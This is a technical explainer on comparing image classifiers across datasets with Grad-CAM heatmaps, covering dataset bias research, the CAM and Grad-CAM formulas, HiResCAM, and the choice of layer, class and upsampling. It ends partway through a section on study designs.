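# Using Grad-CAM Heatmaps to Compare What Image Classifiers Attend To Across Datasets

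## What a Grad-CAM comparison is for

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) shows which regions of an image support the score that a neural network gives to a class. It produces a coarse heatmap, which researchers usually lay over the photograph in colour. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM*, mainly to explain single predictions, such as why a network labelled a picture "tiger cat". Researchers can also use it to compare networks. They train one classifier on one collection of photographs and a second classifier on another, give both the same test images, and check whether the heatmaps highlight the same regions. They usually do this because a classifier that does well on images from its own collection often does much worse on photographs of the same objects from another collection.

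### Classifiers, feature maps and heatmaps

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a score, or logit, for each class it has learned. A final step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern is present and low values elsewhere. Filters in the early layers respond to simple local patterns, and filters in the late layers respond to something closer to object parts. The feature maps also get coarser in later layers. In VGG-16, a standard network of the mid-2010s, the last convolutional layers have feature maps of 14 × 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224 × 224 input, although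 its value depends on a much larger area of the image.

A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Grad-CAM weights each feature map using the gradient of a class score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps into a heatmap.

Papers often call this heatmap an attention map. In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues describe it as representing "where the model has to look to make the particular decision". They also compared heatmaps with maps of where people had looked while answering questions about a picture, and found a rank correlation of 0.136, against zero for random maps. The comparison with human gaze is only an analogy, because a convolutional network processes the whole image in one pass. Several of the networks in the paper also had no attention mechanism, meaning no built-in component that weights some parts of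 the input above others. Transformers, the other main family of image models, do contain quantities called attention weights, but these are different from Grad-CAM heatmaps. In this report, attention means only the regions that a heatmap highlights.

### Dataset bias

Grad-CAM comparisons across datasets are meant to explain why classifiers do worse on images from collections they weren't trained on, a failure documented before neural networks dominated the field. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) used six photo collections that each included labelled cars and people. For each collection, they trained a classifier on 500 images with the object and 2,000 without, then tested it on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images containing the object above those that don't. For cars, the average was 53.4% when training and test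 images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones. For people, it fell from 43.7% to 23.4%. The worst case was Caltech-101, a set of object pictures gathered through Google. A car classifier trained on it scored 96.9% on its own test images and an average of 26.7% on the other collections.

A few of their results show the opposite. Two of the classifiers for people, one trained on PASCAL VOC, a widely used benchmark, and one on ImageNet, a very large collection of web images, each scored 20.7% on their own test images but averaged 27.1% and 33.9%, respectively, on the other datasets, because two of those datasets were very easy. A change in score between datasets therefore reflects both how well the classifier transfers and how hard the new images are.

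Torralba and Efros also trained a classifier to name the dataset that an image came from. With twelve datasets, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. When they used only cropped images of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They noticed that, among the most recognisable crops, Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and LabelMe had cars that were often partly hidden by small objects.

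They suspected four causes:

- selection bias, where a collection contains particular kinds of scene
- capture bias, where photographers frame an object in similar ways
- label bias, where annotators draw the borders of a category differently
- negative set bias, where the images *without* the object are a poor sample of everything else in the world

The table of cross-dataset scores cannot separate these, so examining negative sets required another experiment that tested each classifier against negatives pooled from all six collections. Performance fell by about 20% for three of the classifiers.

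Their classifiers were support vector machines, an older method, trained on hand-designed image features. Neural networks learn their own features, but the problem persisted. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015), written after deep learning had arrived, still describes large-scale generalisation across datasets as an open research problem. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming game with a modern network and three huge web collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp). The network identified the source of 84.7% of unseen images, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

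That last figure has since become a good example of how little we can infer from an accuracy about its cause. Liu and He argued that their network had learned patterns with some semantic content, partly because its features were also useful for ordinary object classification. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, trained three networks on the same task, got accuracies of 84% to 87%, and attributed most of that performance to image resolution. The three collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and resizing a picture to the network's input size leaves faint traces. When they fed the networks meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When they shrank every photograph to 112 × 112 before enlarging it to 224 × 224, which blurs the traces, accuracy fell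 to between 68% and 72%.

Part of that fall may come from lost detail in the images, and 70% is still about twice the rate of guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou's other main result is that sorting the images into three groups by content, without using the dataset labels, recovers the source only 47% of the time. This is a strict test, because it succeeds only if the images group mainly by source. A simple classifier trained with labels on the same content features reached 67%. How much semantic content contributes is therefore still arguable, but there is clearly a resolution cue, which nobody could have inferred from the original 84.7% accuracy.

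Heatmaps are meant to help here. If one car classifier's heatmaps fall on the bodywork and another's fall on the road, the researcher has a candidate explanation for why the second fails on cars in a showroom. Heatmaps can only help with causes that have a location in the image. Resizing traces, for example, run through the whole picture, so a heatmap would do little to reveal them.

### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

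Grad-CAM descends directly from class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). They wanted to locate objects using networks trained only on image-level labels, such as "this picture contains a hen", which don't indicate where the hen is.

Their method depends on a particular design. After the last convolutional layer, the network pools each feature map into a single number, its average, and the class score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Write $f_k(p)$ for the activation of feature map $k$ at position $p$ of the grid, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects that feature map to class $c$. Leaving out the constant that turns a sum into an average, the class score is

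$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \Big( \sum_p f_k(p) \Big) = \sum_p \Big( \sum_k w_k^c f_k(p) \Big).$$

The second form adds the same terms in a different order, which splits the score into one contribution per position. The sum inside the last brackets, $M_c(p) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(p)$, is the class activation map. On a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part, and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part. In pictures of people brushing their teeth, the map for that activity highlighted the toothbrush.

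Zhou and colleagues define the map as indicating "the discriminative image regions used by the CNN to identify that category". The word "used" is reasonable because the contributions add up to the class score. But each contribution comes from a cell of the last feature maps, and each cell draws on a wide area of the image, so attributing its contribution to the patch of pixels beneath it is an approximation.

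Most networks, however, did not have this design. VGG-16 and its contemporaries passed their feature maps through fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every activation, and no single weight ties a feature map to a class. Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers with averaging and retrain the network on 1.3 million images, which usually lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. This is awkward for someone who wants to compare existing classifiers, because the map comes from a modified network instead of the original.

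Selvaraju and colleagues removed the requirement with Grad-CAM, which replaces the learned weights $w_k^c$ with weights computed from gradients. These gradients exist for any network that can be trained in the normal way. They showed that the two methods give the same map, up to a constant factor, on a network with the CAM design. Grad-CAM also worked on an unmodified VGG-16, which had a classification error of 30.4%, compared with 33.4% for the version modified for CAM. Its heatmaps located objects about as well as CAM's (an error of 56.5% against 57.2%). Researchers could then produce heatmaps for two trained classifiers without changing either one.

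### The doctor and nurse experiment

The same paper contains an early example of using heatmaps to find a fault in training data, in this case a gender stereotype. Liu and He distinguish this kind of social bias from dataset bias, which concerns how well a collection represents the world. In their example, a dataset of indoor furniture has little social bias but is still very unrepresentative. In the doctor and nurse experiment, the fault was both a social bias and a dataset bias.

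Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet to tell doctors from nurses. For each class they used the top 250 images from a popular search engine. The classifier did well on other images from the search engine. Its accuracy was 82% on a test set with a more even balance of men and women.

The Grad-CAM heatmaps for its predictions highlighted faces and hair. The classifier had mislabelled several women doctors as nurses, and male nurses as doctors. The researchers then checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They retrained the classifier on a set with more male nurses and female doctors but the same number of images per class. Accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90%. On a picture of a nurse that both versions classified correctly, the first version's heatmap highlighted the face, while the second's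 highlighted the short sleeves of the uniform. On two pictures of doctors that only the second version classified correctly, its heatmaps highlighted the white coat and the stethoscope.

A heatmap over a face is compatible with a classifier using gender, but also with it using age, expression, glasses or a surgical cap. Selvaraju and colleagues interpreted it as gender, and the pattern of errors, the count of men and women in the training images, and the result of retraining support that interpretation. The heatmaps suggested the hypothesis, but they may not have been necessary, since sorting the classifier's mistakes by the person's gender would have suggested it too.

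A classifier that went by gender alone, calling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse, would get 85.5% of the original search results right (the average of 78% and 93%), but only 50% of a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each class. The actual classifier got 82% on the balanced test set, so it must have used other cues as well, and a heatmap concentrated on the face somewhat exaggerates how much it relied on gender.

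The retraining is the best evidence in the experiment, but it is thin by later standards because there was only one training run before and one after, and the added images may have differed from the old ones in more than gender. Rebalancing also does not reliably remove bias. *Women also Snowboard* (2018), a paper on gender bias in image captions, describes an earlier finding about photographs labelled "basketball". Black and white people appeared in them about equally often, yet models learned to treat the presence of a Black person as a sign of basketball, possibly because white people were far more common in the rest of the dataset. Balancing one category does not fix that sort of imbalance, and balancing every possible combination is infeasible. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) also cites evidence that evening out the numbers of men and women does not by itself remove a model's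 bias.

### Three claims

When two classifiers produce different heatmaps, three further claims each need their own evidence: that the classifiers rely on different things, that their training data caused this difference, and that the difference explains why one of them fails on new images.

The most modest claim is that the maps differ. This claim is only about grids of numbers, and testing it mostly requires care. Two networks trained on the same images from different random starting points will also produce different heatmaps, so a difference between datasets is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between two such networks. Three well-chosen pictures, as in the doctor and nurse experiment, cannot establish that.

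A stronger claim is that the two models *use* different regions, meaning that altering a region would change one model's output more than the other's. Grad-CAM does not alter the image. Its weights come from what Selvaraju and colleagues call a "partial linearization" of the network, a linear approximation that holds for small changes to the image, and covering up a face is a large change. Experiments are needed to check whether the heatmap matches the effect of such a change, and the result can vary between networks.

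Most people want to claim that the difference in what two models use explains a failure to generalise. Even a true account of what each model uses is not enough to support this, because two models can use different regions and fail for some unrelated reason, such as image resolution. For example, *Refining Tuberculosis Detection in CXR Imaging* compares a network trained directly on the target chest X-rays with networks that had first learned a larger, related task. All of them separated sick from healthy patients perfectly on the test set, but the networks with the extra training relied on regions closer to those that medical experts would use, and they also did better on X-rays from an independent dataset. Using better regions may have helped them generalise, but seeing more images in advance can also improve generalisation by itself, with the better regions as a side effect. To choose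 between these explanations, someone would have to change what the network can use while holding the rest of its training fixed.

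## Computing the heatmap

Grad-CAM takes a trained network, one image, one class and one convolutional layer, and produces one heatmap. The researcher chooses the class, the layer and several smaller details, and different choices can give very different heatmaps for the same network and image. Anyone comparing two networks has to make the same choices for both. Otherwise they may mistake an effect of the settings for an effect of the training data.

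### The algorithm

1. The network processes the image in the normal way (the forward pass). The program keeps the feature maps of the chosen layer and the score of the chosen class.
2. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, works back from the class score to the chosen layer. It gives one gradient of the score for every cell of every feature map. The network's own weights do not change.
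3. For each feature map, or channel, the program averages the gradients over all positions. This gives one weight per channel.
4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds up the results, cell by cell.
5. It replaces negative sums with zero, an operation known as ReLU (rectified linear unit).
6. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image (upsampling) and usually rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

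The notation is the same as for CAM, with $f_k(p)$ for an activation and $S_c$ for the class score. Let $Z$ be the number of positions in the grid. The weight from step 3 is

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_p \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(p)},$$

and steps 4 and 5 give the heatmap

$$L_c(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(p) \Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0).$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ does not vary with position. The gradients only determine how much each feature map contributes to the heatmap, and the spatial pattern comes entirely from the activations.

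### When Grad-CAM and CAM agree

CAM works on networks that average each feature map and then apply one linear layer. With the averaging constant and the bias $b_c$ written out, the class score of such a network is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_p f_k(p).$$

Raising one activation $f_k(p)$ by a small amount raises the average of its feature map by $1/Z$ of that amount, so

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(p)} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}.$$

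The right-hand side is the same at every position, so averaging it over positions gives $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c / Z$. The weighted sum in Grad-CAM is therefore the class activation map (CAM) divided by $Z$. Rescaling the heatmap removes the factor $1/Z$, because it is the same for every channel and cell. The only remaining difference is the ReLU, which is not in the original CAM formula.

### A worked example

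In other networks the gradient can vary from cell to cell, and then the averaging step can put the peak of the heatmap in the wrong place. Take a layer with two channels and a 2 × 2 grid. The activations $f$ and gradients $g$ are

$$f_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad g_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \quad f_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 3 \end{bmatrix}, \quad g_2 = \begin{bmatrix} -0.2 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & -0.2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

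The average gradient is 0.5 for channel 1 and −0.2 for channel 2. Grad-CAM therefore gives

$$0.5 f_1 - 0.2 f_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ -0.4 & -0.6 \end{bmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\; \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The heatmap peaks in the top-left cell, but the gradient of channel 1 is zero there, so a slight change to the activation of 4 would not change the class score. Channel 2 is inactive in that cell. The cell's value is high because Grad-CAM averages channel 1's gradients over all four cells and applies that average to each of them, including this one, so the gradients from the other three cells raise its value.

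Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed a remedy. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

$$H_c(p) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(p)} \, f_k(p).$$

For the same numbers this gives

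$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -0.4 & -0.6 \end{bmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\; \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

and the peak moves to the top-right cell.

Suppose a single linear layer takes these eight activations directly as input. The gradients are then the weights of that layer, and the four HiResCAM values before the ReLU are the contributions of the four cells to the score. They add up to zero, so the score equals the bias. Deleting the activation of 4 would not change the score. The four Grad-CAM values add up to 1.5, which does not correspond to any quantity in the calculation of the score.

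### Which networks and layers this affects

The peak can move only if the gradient varies within a feature map. Whether it does depends on what the network does with the feature maps after the chosen layer. Draelos and Carin proved the following for the different designs:

| Network and layer | Can Grad-CAM misplace credit? | Does HiResCAM show the exact contributions? |
|---|---|---|
| Last feature maps, then averaging and one linear layer (ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | No, it matches CAM | Yes, it also matches CAM |
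| Last feature maps, then one fully connected layer without averaging | Yes | Yes |
| Last feature maps, then several fully connected layers (VGG-16, AlexNet) | Yes | No guarantee |
| An earlier layer of any of these networks | Yes | No guarantee |

For a ResNet, the match holds only for the feature maps that go directly into the averaging. If a program reads the maps one operation earlier, for instance before the final ReLU, the gradient is zero wherever that ReLU outputs zero, so it varies across the grid again.

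To measure the error, Draelos and Carin built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging and trained them on PASCAL VOC 2012. They computed the distance between each heatmap and the true contributions. For HiResCAM the distance is zero by construction. For Grad-CAM it was never zero, and the class averages on the ResNet variant ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. Grad-CAM also tended to highlight larger areas. Crowd workers compared pairs of heatmaps for 250 combinations of image and class, without knowing which method had produced each heatmap. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM highlight 14% of the time. For potted plants, they judged the HiResCAM highlight to be bigger 68% of the time and the Grad-CAM highlight 22% of the time.

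On the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM's larger heatmaps scored slightly better than HiResCAM's on overlap with the objects' outlines, with an average IoU (the shared area divided by the combined area) of 31.8% against 29.1%. So Grad-CAM's averaging can make a classifier appear to rely on the whole object when it relies on a part. It can also highlight the wrong object. On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung findings, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

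Draelos and Carin chose these networks so that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would differ. The problem doesn't affect the last feature maps of an ordinary ResNet. It is a serious concern for VGG-16, which many older Grad-CAM papers used, and HiResCAM offers no guarantee for that network either. Researchers who can choose the architecture can avoid the problem by training ResNets on both datasets.

### Choosing the layer

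Most papers compute the heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that this layer offers the best compromise because its feature maps respond to parts of objects and still record position, which fully connected layers lose. In AlexNet and VGG-16, their heatmaps for "tiger cat" matched the cat less well at shallower layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, heatmaps from neighbouring layers were mostly similar but differed more where the feature map dimensions changed.

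The last layer has a disadvantage for comparing datasets, which may differ in texture or fine detail that earlier layers represent more directly. *Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the heatmaps of all convolutional layers. Because uninformative layers add noise to a plain average, the method weights each layer by its importance and clips extreme weights at a percentile the user sets. The resulting heatmaps overlapped with object outlines better than those from the last layer alone. This is weak evidence of accuracy because, as Draelos and Carin point out, if a classifier recognises boats by the water, a correct heatmap should highlight the water. The adjustable percentile can also bias a comparison, since someone who tries several values and keeps the one that shows the clearest difference between two models has partly created that difference.

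If two networks have the same architecture, the obvious choice is to use the same layer in both. Networks with different architectures have no exactly matching layers, and the mismatch will cause some of the difference between their heatmaps.

### Choosing the class

A heatmap can show which parts of an image support its true class or the class that the network predicted. These classes are the same when the network is right. When it is wrong, the two heatmaps show which parts of the image supported the wrong class and which supported the true one. Selvaraju and colleagues used both to diagnose VGG-16's errors.

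Computing each heatmap for the model's predicted class can make a comparison of two models misleading. If one model labels a picture "wolf" and the other labels it "husky", their heatmaps show evidence for different classes and may differ even if the models are nearly identical inside. Using the true class for both models avoids this problem. Restricting the comparison to images that both models classify correctly also avoids it, but leaves out the failures that the comparison is usually meant to explain.

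Computing the heatmap for the true class creates a smaller problem. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for any class, however low its predicted probability, and rescaling the values to between 0 and 1 hides how weak the evidence was. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the heatmaps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness, which is useful for locating objects, but it also shows that a sensible heatmap can mislead when used to explain a prediction, since the network had all but ruled out "boxer". It helps to record the class probability next to every heatmap.

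### Before or after the softmax

Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the class score before the softmax. Some programs use the probability $P_c$ instead, which changes the gradient to

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial f_k(p)} = P_c \Big( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(p)} - \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial f_k(p)} \Big).$$

A Grad-CAM heatmap can be computed from the gradient of a class's score before the softmax or of its probability after it. The probability's gradient is proportional to the class score's gradient minus the average gradient of all the class scores, weighted by probability. A heatmap from the score therefore highlights whatever raises the class score, even if it raises the other scores equally, while a heatmap from the probability highlights what favours the class over its competitors. When the network is almost certain of the class, however, the result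 of this subtraction is close to zero, and the probability heatmap may contain little except rounding errors.

A subtler weakness of the score is that two classifiers can give the same probabilities on every image but have different heatmaps, as Oh and Noh show in *Beyond Softmax*. In a network of the CAM design, adding the same number $\delta$ to the weights that connect feature map $i$ to every class raises all the class scores by the same amount, $\delta$ times the average of $f_i$. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities don't change. But the class activation map gains an extra term, $\delta f_i(p)$. A positive $\delta$ brightens the regions where feature map $i$ is active, and a sufficiently negative one makes them vanish.

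How often training produces such pairs depends partly on the number of classes. Under plain gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss, the updates to a channel's weights add up to zero across the classes, so the part of the weights that all classes share stays at its random starting value. This shared part is the average of the starting weights across classes. It is small with 1,000 classes, because the random values nearly cancel out, but it can be substantial with two, such as doctors and nurses. It will also differ between any two networks that start from different random weights.

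Oh and Noh's solution is to copy the network's final layers, retrain the copy to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, and compute the heatmap from the copy. To test it, they multiplied images by their heatmaps, which leaves only the highlighted parts visible, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. For Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 that classifies birds, the average drop shrank from 46.4% to 19.1%. But the test favours large heatmaps, since a heatmap that covered everything would cause no drop. The method also explains a retrained copy instead of the original classifier, which is the difficulty Grad-CAM was designed to remove. To compare two particular classes, it is simpler to take the gradient of the difference between their scores, $S_a - S_b$. Any amount added to both scores cancels, and no retraining is needed.

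### Negative evidence

The ReLU sets every cell with a negative weighted sum to zero. In the worked example, the bottom row had values of −0.4 and −0.6, so it counted against the class, but the heatmap shows it as zero. A zero can therefore mean that a region had no effect or that it lowered the score. Suppose two car classifiers both highlight the bodywork, but a showroom floor counts against "car" in only one of them. Their heatmaps could be identical, and comparing them would not show why that classifier fails in showrooms.

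Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because negative cells often belong to other objects in the picture. They measured its effect by drawing a box around the highlighted region and counting how often the network got the class or the box wrong. Without the ReLU, the error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good argument for using the ReLU to find objects, but it matters less when comparing what two models use.

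The discarded information is easy to recover. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients and run the rest of the algorithm unchanged, which highlights the regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. In the worked example, the reversed heatmap is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{bmatrix}.$$

A comparison can report both heatmaps for each model. When all the cells are negative, the ordinary heatmap is empty, and a program that divides by the maximum will fail or return meaningless values. The program has to catch these cases, and the researcher should report how many each model produced. Leaving them out without saying so could bias the comparison if one model produces more of them.

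### Binary classifiers

Many yes-or-no classifiers have a single output, $s$, which is positive for yes and negative for no. The gradient of $s$ always gives the evidence for yes, so when the answer is no, the ordinary heatmap shows the evidence against the network's decision.

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, faced this problem with a classifier for 40 attributes of celebrity faces, such as blond hair. They take the gradient of $|s|$, the absolute value of the score. The network computes the probability of yes as $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, so the probability of no is $1 - \sigma(s) = \sigma(-s)$. The score for no is therefore $-s$, and the score for whichever answer the network gives is $|s|$. Taking the absolute value leaves the gradients unchanged when the answer is yes and reverses their sign when it is no.

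Using $|s|$ amounts to choosing the predicted class and has the same consequence for comparisons. If one model predicts that a person has blond hair and the other predicts that they do not, the heatmaps from $|s|$ show evidence for opposite answers. Using the plain gradient of $s$ for both models shows evidence for the same answer. Either choice is defensible, but readers cannot interpret a paper's heatmaps for negative answers unless the paper states which one it used.

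### Resolution and upsampling

A ResNet that takes 224 × 224 pixel images ends in 7 × 7 feature maps, so its heatmap has 49 values, one for each block of 32 × 32 pixels. Upsampling the heatmap to the size of the image produces 50,176 values but adds no information, because they are all calculated from the original 49.

Bilinear interpolation is the usual way to upsample the heatmap to the size of the image. It sets each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest cells, producing smooth blobs whose curved edges can look as if they follow the outline of an object. The exact position of an edge between two cells, however, depends on the interpolation formula. Nearest-neighbour upsampling instead copies the value of the closest cell, so the heatmap appears as a grid of blocks. This is less attractive but shows the heatmap's resolution more accurately.

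The coarse grid affects small and thin objects most. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM heatmaps as a starting point for outlining objects, the result missed some bicycles. They suspected that the coarse grid was the cause, although their VGG-16 had 14 × 14 cells, four times as many as a ResNet. With 7 × 7 cells, a stethoscope in a picture of a doctor may share its cell with part of the white coat, and comparing heatmaps would then not show which of the two a classifier uses.

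Upsampling also affects statistical tests, because a test that treats each pixel as a separate observation counts about a thousand times more data than the heatmap contains. Even the 49 cells are not independent, since each one draws on a large, overlapping area of the image. A sensible test therefore uses one similarity value per image. Serianni and colleagues shrink the object mask to the size of the heatmap before comparing the two, which keeps the calculation at the resolution of the data. Two heatmaps from the same layer of the same architecture can be compared without resizing either.

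A larger input image produces a larger grid, but it also makes every object bigger than is typical in the network's training images, which may change the prediction. The researcher has to resize all test images in the same way for both models, even if the two training datasets have different typical resolutions.

### Variants of Grad-CAM

Most successors of Grad-CAM keep the overall recipe and replace one or two steps.

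| Method | Step it changes | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | Averaging | Refines the channel weights with higher-order derivatives, to cope with several objects of the same class |
| LayerCAM | Averaging | Multiplies activations by gradients cell by cell, much like HiResCAM |
| Score-CAM | Gradient and averaging | Masks the image with each feature map in turn and uses the change in the class score as the weight |
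| Ablation-CAM | Gradient and averaging | Switches off each channel in turn and uses the drop in the score as the weight |
| Expected Grad-CAM | Gradient | Averages gradients over a range of altered images |

*Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) changes the gradient to correct for saturation. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and a class score can level off once the evidence for it is strong. An important feature then has a small gradient and gets a low weight. The method averages gradients along paths between the image and reference images drawn from the data, where the score has not yet levelled off. Saturation cannot affect the last feature maps of a ResNet, because the class score is a linear function of them and its gradient is constant. It can affect a ResNet's earlier layers and all the convolutional layers of VGG-16.

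Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM need no gradients, but they run the network once for each channel, and a late layer can have hundreds of channels or more. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The extra forward passes add up when a comparison covers thousands of images and several models.

### Similar heatmaps for different classes

Grad-CAM heatmaps are supposed to be specific to a class. In the picture of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the heatmap for "boxer" covers the dog. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested a harder situation, where two classes are competing labels for the same image.

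Williamson and colleagues took 1,000 validation images for each network and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each image, they computed heatmaps for the most probable class and the runner-up, then measured how much the top 5% of pixels in the two heatmaps overlapped. Two random selections of that size would share 5% of their pixels on average. They then tested whether the median overlap was below 50%, which they treat as a lenient standard for telling two classes apart.

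On ImageNet, Grad-CAM met this standard with DenseNet-201 but not with ResNet-50, VGG-19 or ConvNeXt-Large. Ablation-CAM passed and failed on the same models. Grad-CAM++ failed only on ResNet-50, Score-CAM only on VGG-19, and LayerCAM on both. The p-values for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were 1, which in a one-sided test suggests that the typical overlap was above half. Williamson and colleagues describe such heatmaps as "nearly identical", but the test can't establish this because an overlap of 60% would give the same result as one of 95%. The measure is also coarse. On a 7 × 7 grid, 5% of the area is about two and a half cells, so the overlap depends almost entirely on where the peak is.

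The good result for DenseNet depended on the layer. At the last convolution, all five methods passed. At the final normalisation layer, just before the averaging, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM all failed. Williamson and colleagues attribute the difference to sparsity, since fewer than 20 channels were active at the last convolution, compared with roughly 1,050 at the normalisation layer. But the last convolution of DenseNet-201 has only 32 channels, while the classifier takes 1,920 as input, most of them from earlier layers. A heatmap from the last convolution therefore covers a small part of the classifier's input, and it may be more specific to a class because it omits the rest.

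Heatmaps for two classes can overlap and both be correct. The second-highest-scoring class for a picture of a terrier is often another breed of dog, and the dog's head is evidence for both. At the last feature maps of a ResNet, Grad-CAM shows the exact positive contributions to each score, so an overlap there means the same cells raise both scores. Neither heatmap shows why the network scored one breed higher than the other.

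Williamson and colleagues' own method, also called CASE, tries to isolate that preference. It uses the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients, and removes from the target's gradient the part that points in the same direction. If $\gamma$ is the target's gradient and $\bar\gamma$ the average for the confused classes, CASE uses

$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\langle \gamma, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2} \, \bar\gamma,$$

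where $\langle \gamma, \bar\gamma \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks and at both DenseNet layers. This is partly by design, because the runner-up is often one of the classes whose gradient the formula removes. Covering the top 5% of pixels lowered the confidence of ResNet-50 by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, a difference well within chance. On VGG-19, covering the pixels chosen by LayerCAM or Score-CAM had a significantly larger effect than covering those chosen by CASE.

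Heatmaps may mainly show where a network has strong activations, whatever the class. In a comparison across datasets, two models could then produce similar heatmaps because both respond strongly to the main object, even if their predictions depend on different details. A quick check is to compute a second heatmap for each model's runner-up class. If changing the class changes the heatmap about as little as changing the model does, the comparison provides little information about the evidence for that particular class. In that case, the gradient of the difference between the two class scores is a better starting point.

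### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, commonly 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Its layers repeatedly mix information between the tokens. It has no convolutional feature maps for Grad-CAM to weight. Williamson and colleagues restrict their claims to convolutional networks and think transformers need different methods, but Oh and Noh include transformers among the networks Grad-CAM can handle.

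To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, the program arranges the patch tokens in a grid. A 224 × 224 image yields 196 patches, so the grid is 14 × 14. Each entry of a token then acts as a channel, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. Many vision transformers add an extra token that stands for the whole image, and the classifier uses only that token. In these models, the patch tokens no longer influence the class score after the last layer, so their gradients there are zero and the heatmap is empty. The program therefore has to use patch tokens from before the last exchange of information between tokens.

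Even then, a token's position is a less reliable guide than a cell's position in a convolutional network. Any token can take in information from any part of the image, so a highlighted patch may carry evidence from elsewhere. The gradients also differ from token to token, which brings back the averaging problem from the worked example. If one model is a transformer and the other a ResNet, a difference between their heatmaps could easily come from the architecture, so it would be poor evidence about the data.

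## Choosing the models and images to compare

A Grad-CAM comparison can vary the test images, the training data or the task, and this choice determines which question the heatmaps can answer.

### Four designs

| What the researcher varies | Question the design can answer | Is a cell-by-cell comparison possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Test images: one model, photographs from several datasets | Does this model highlight different things in different kinds of photograph? | No |
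| Training dataset: one model per dataset, same test images | Do models trained on different collections highlight different regions? | Yes |
| One property of the training data: models trained on altered versions of one dataset, same test images | Does this property change what a model highlights? | Yes |
| Task: a classifier trained to name the dataset an image came from | Which regions give away an image's source? | Only with another model on the same images |

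Running one model on several datasets takes the least compute because it needs no training. It could show that a car classifier highlights bodywork in images from the dataset it was trained on and road in images from another. Without a second model trained on different data, though, the comparison can't establish that the training data caused this difference.

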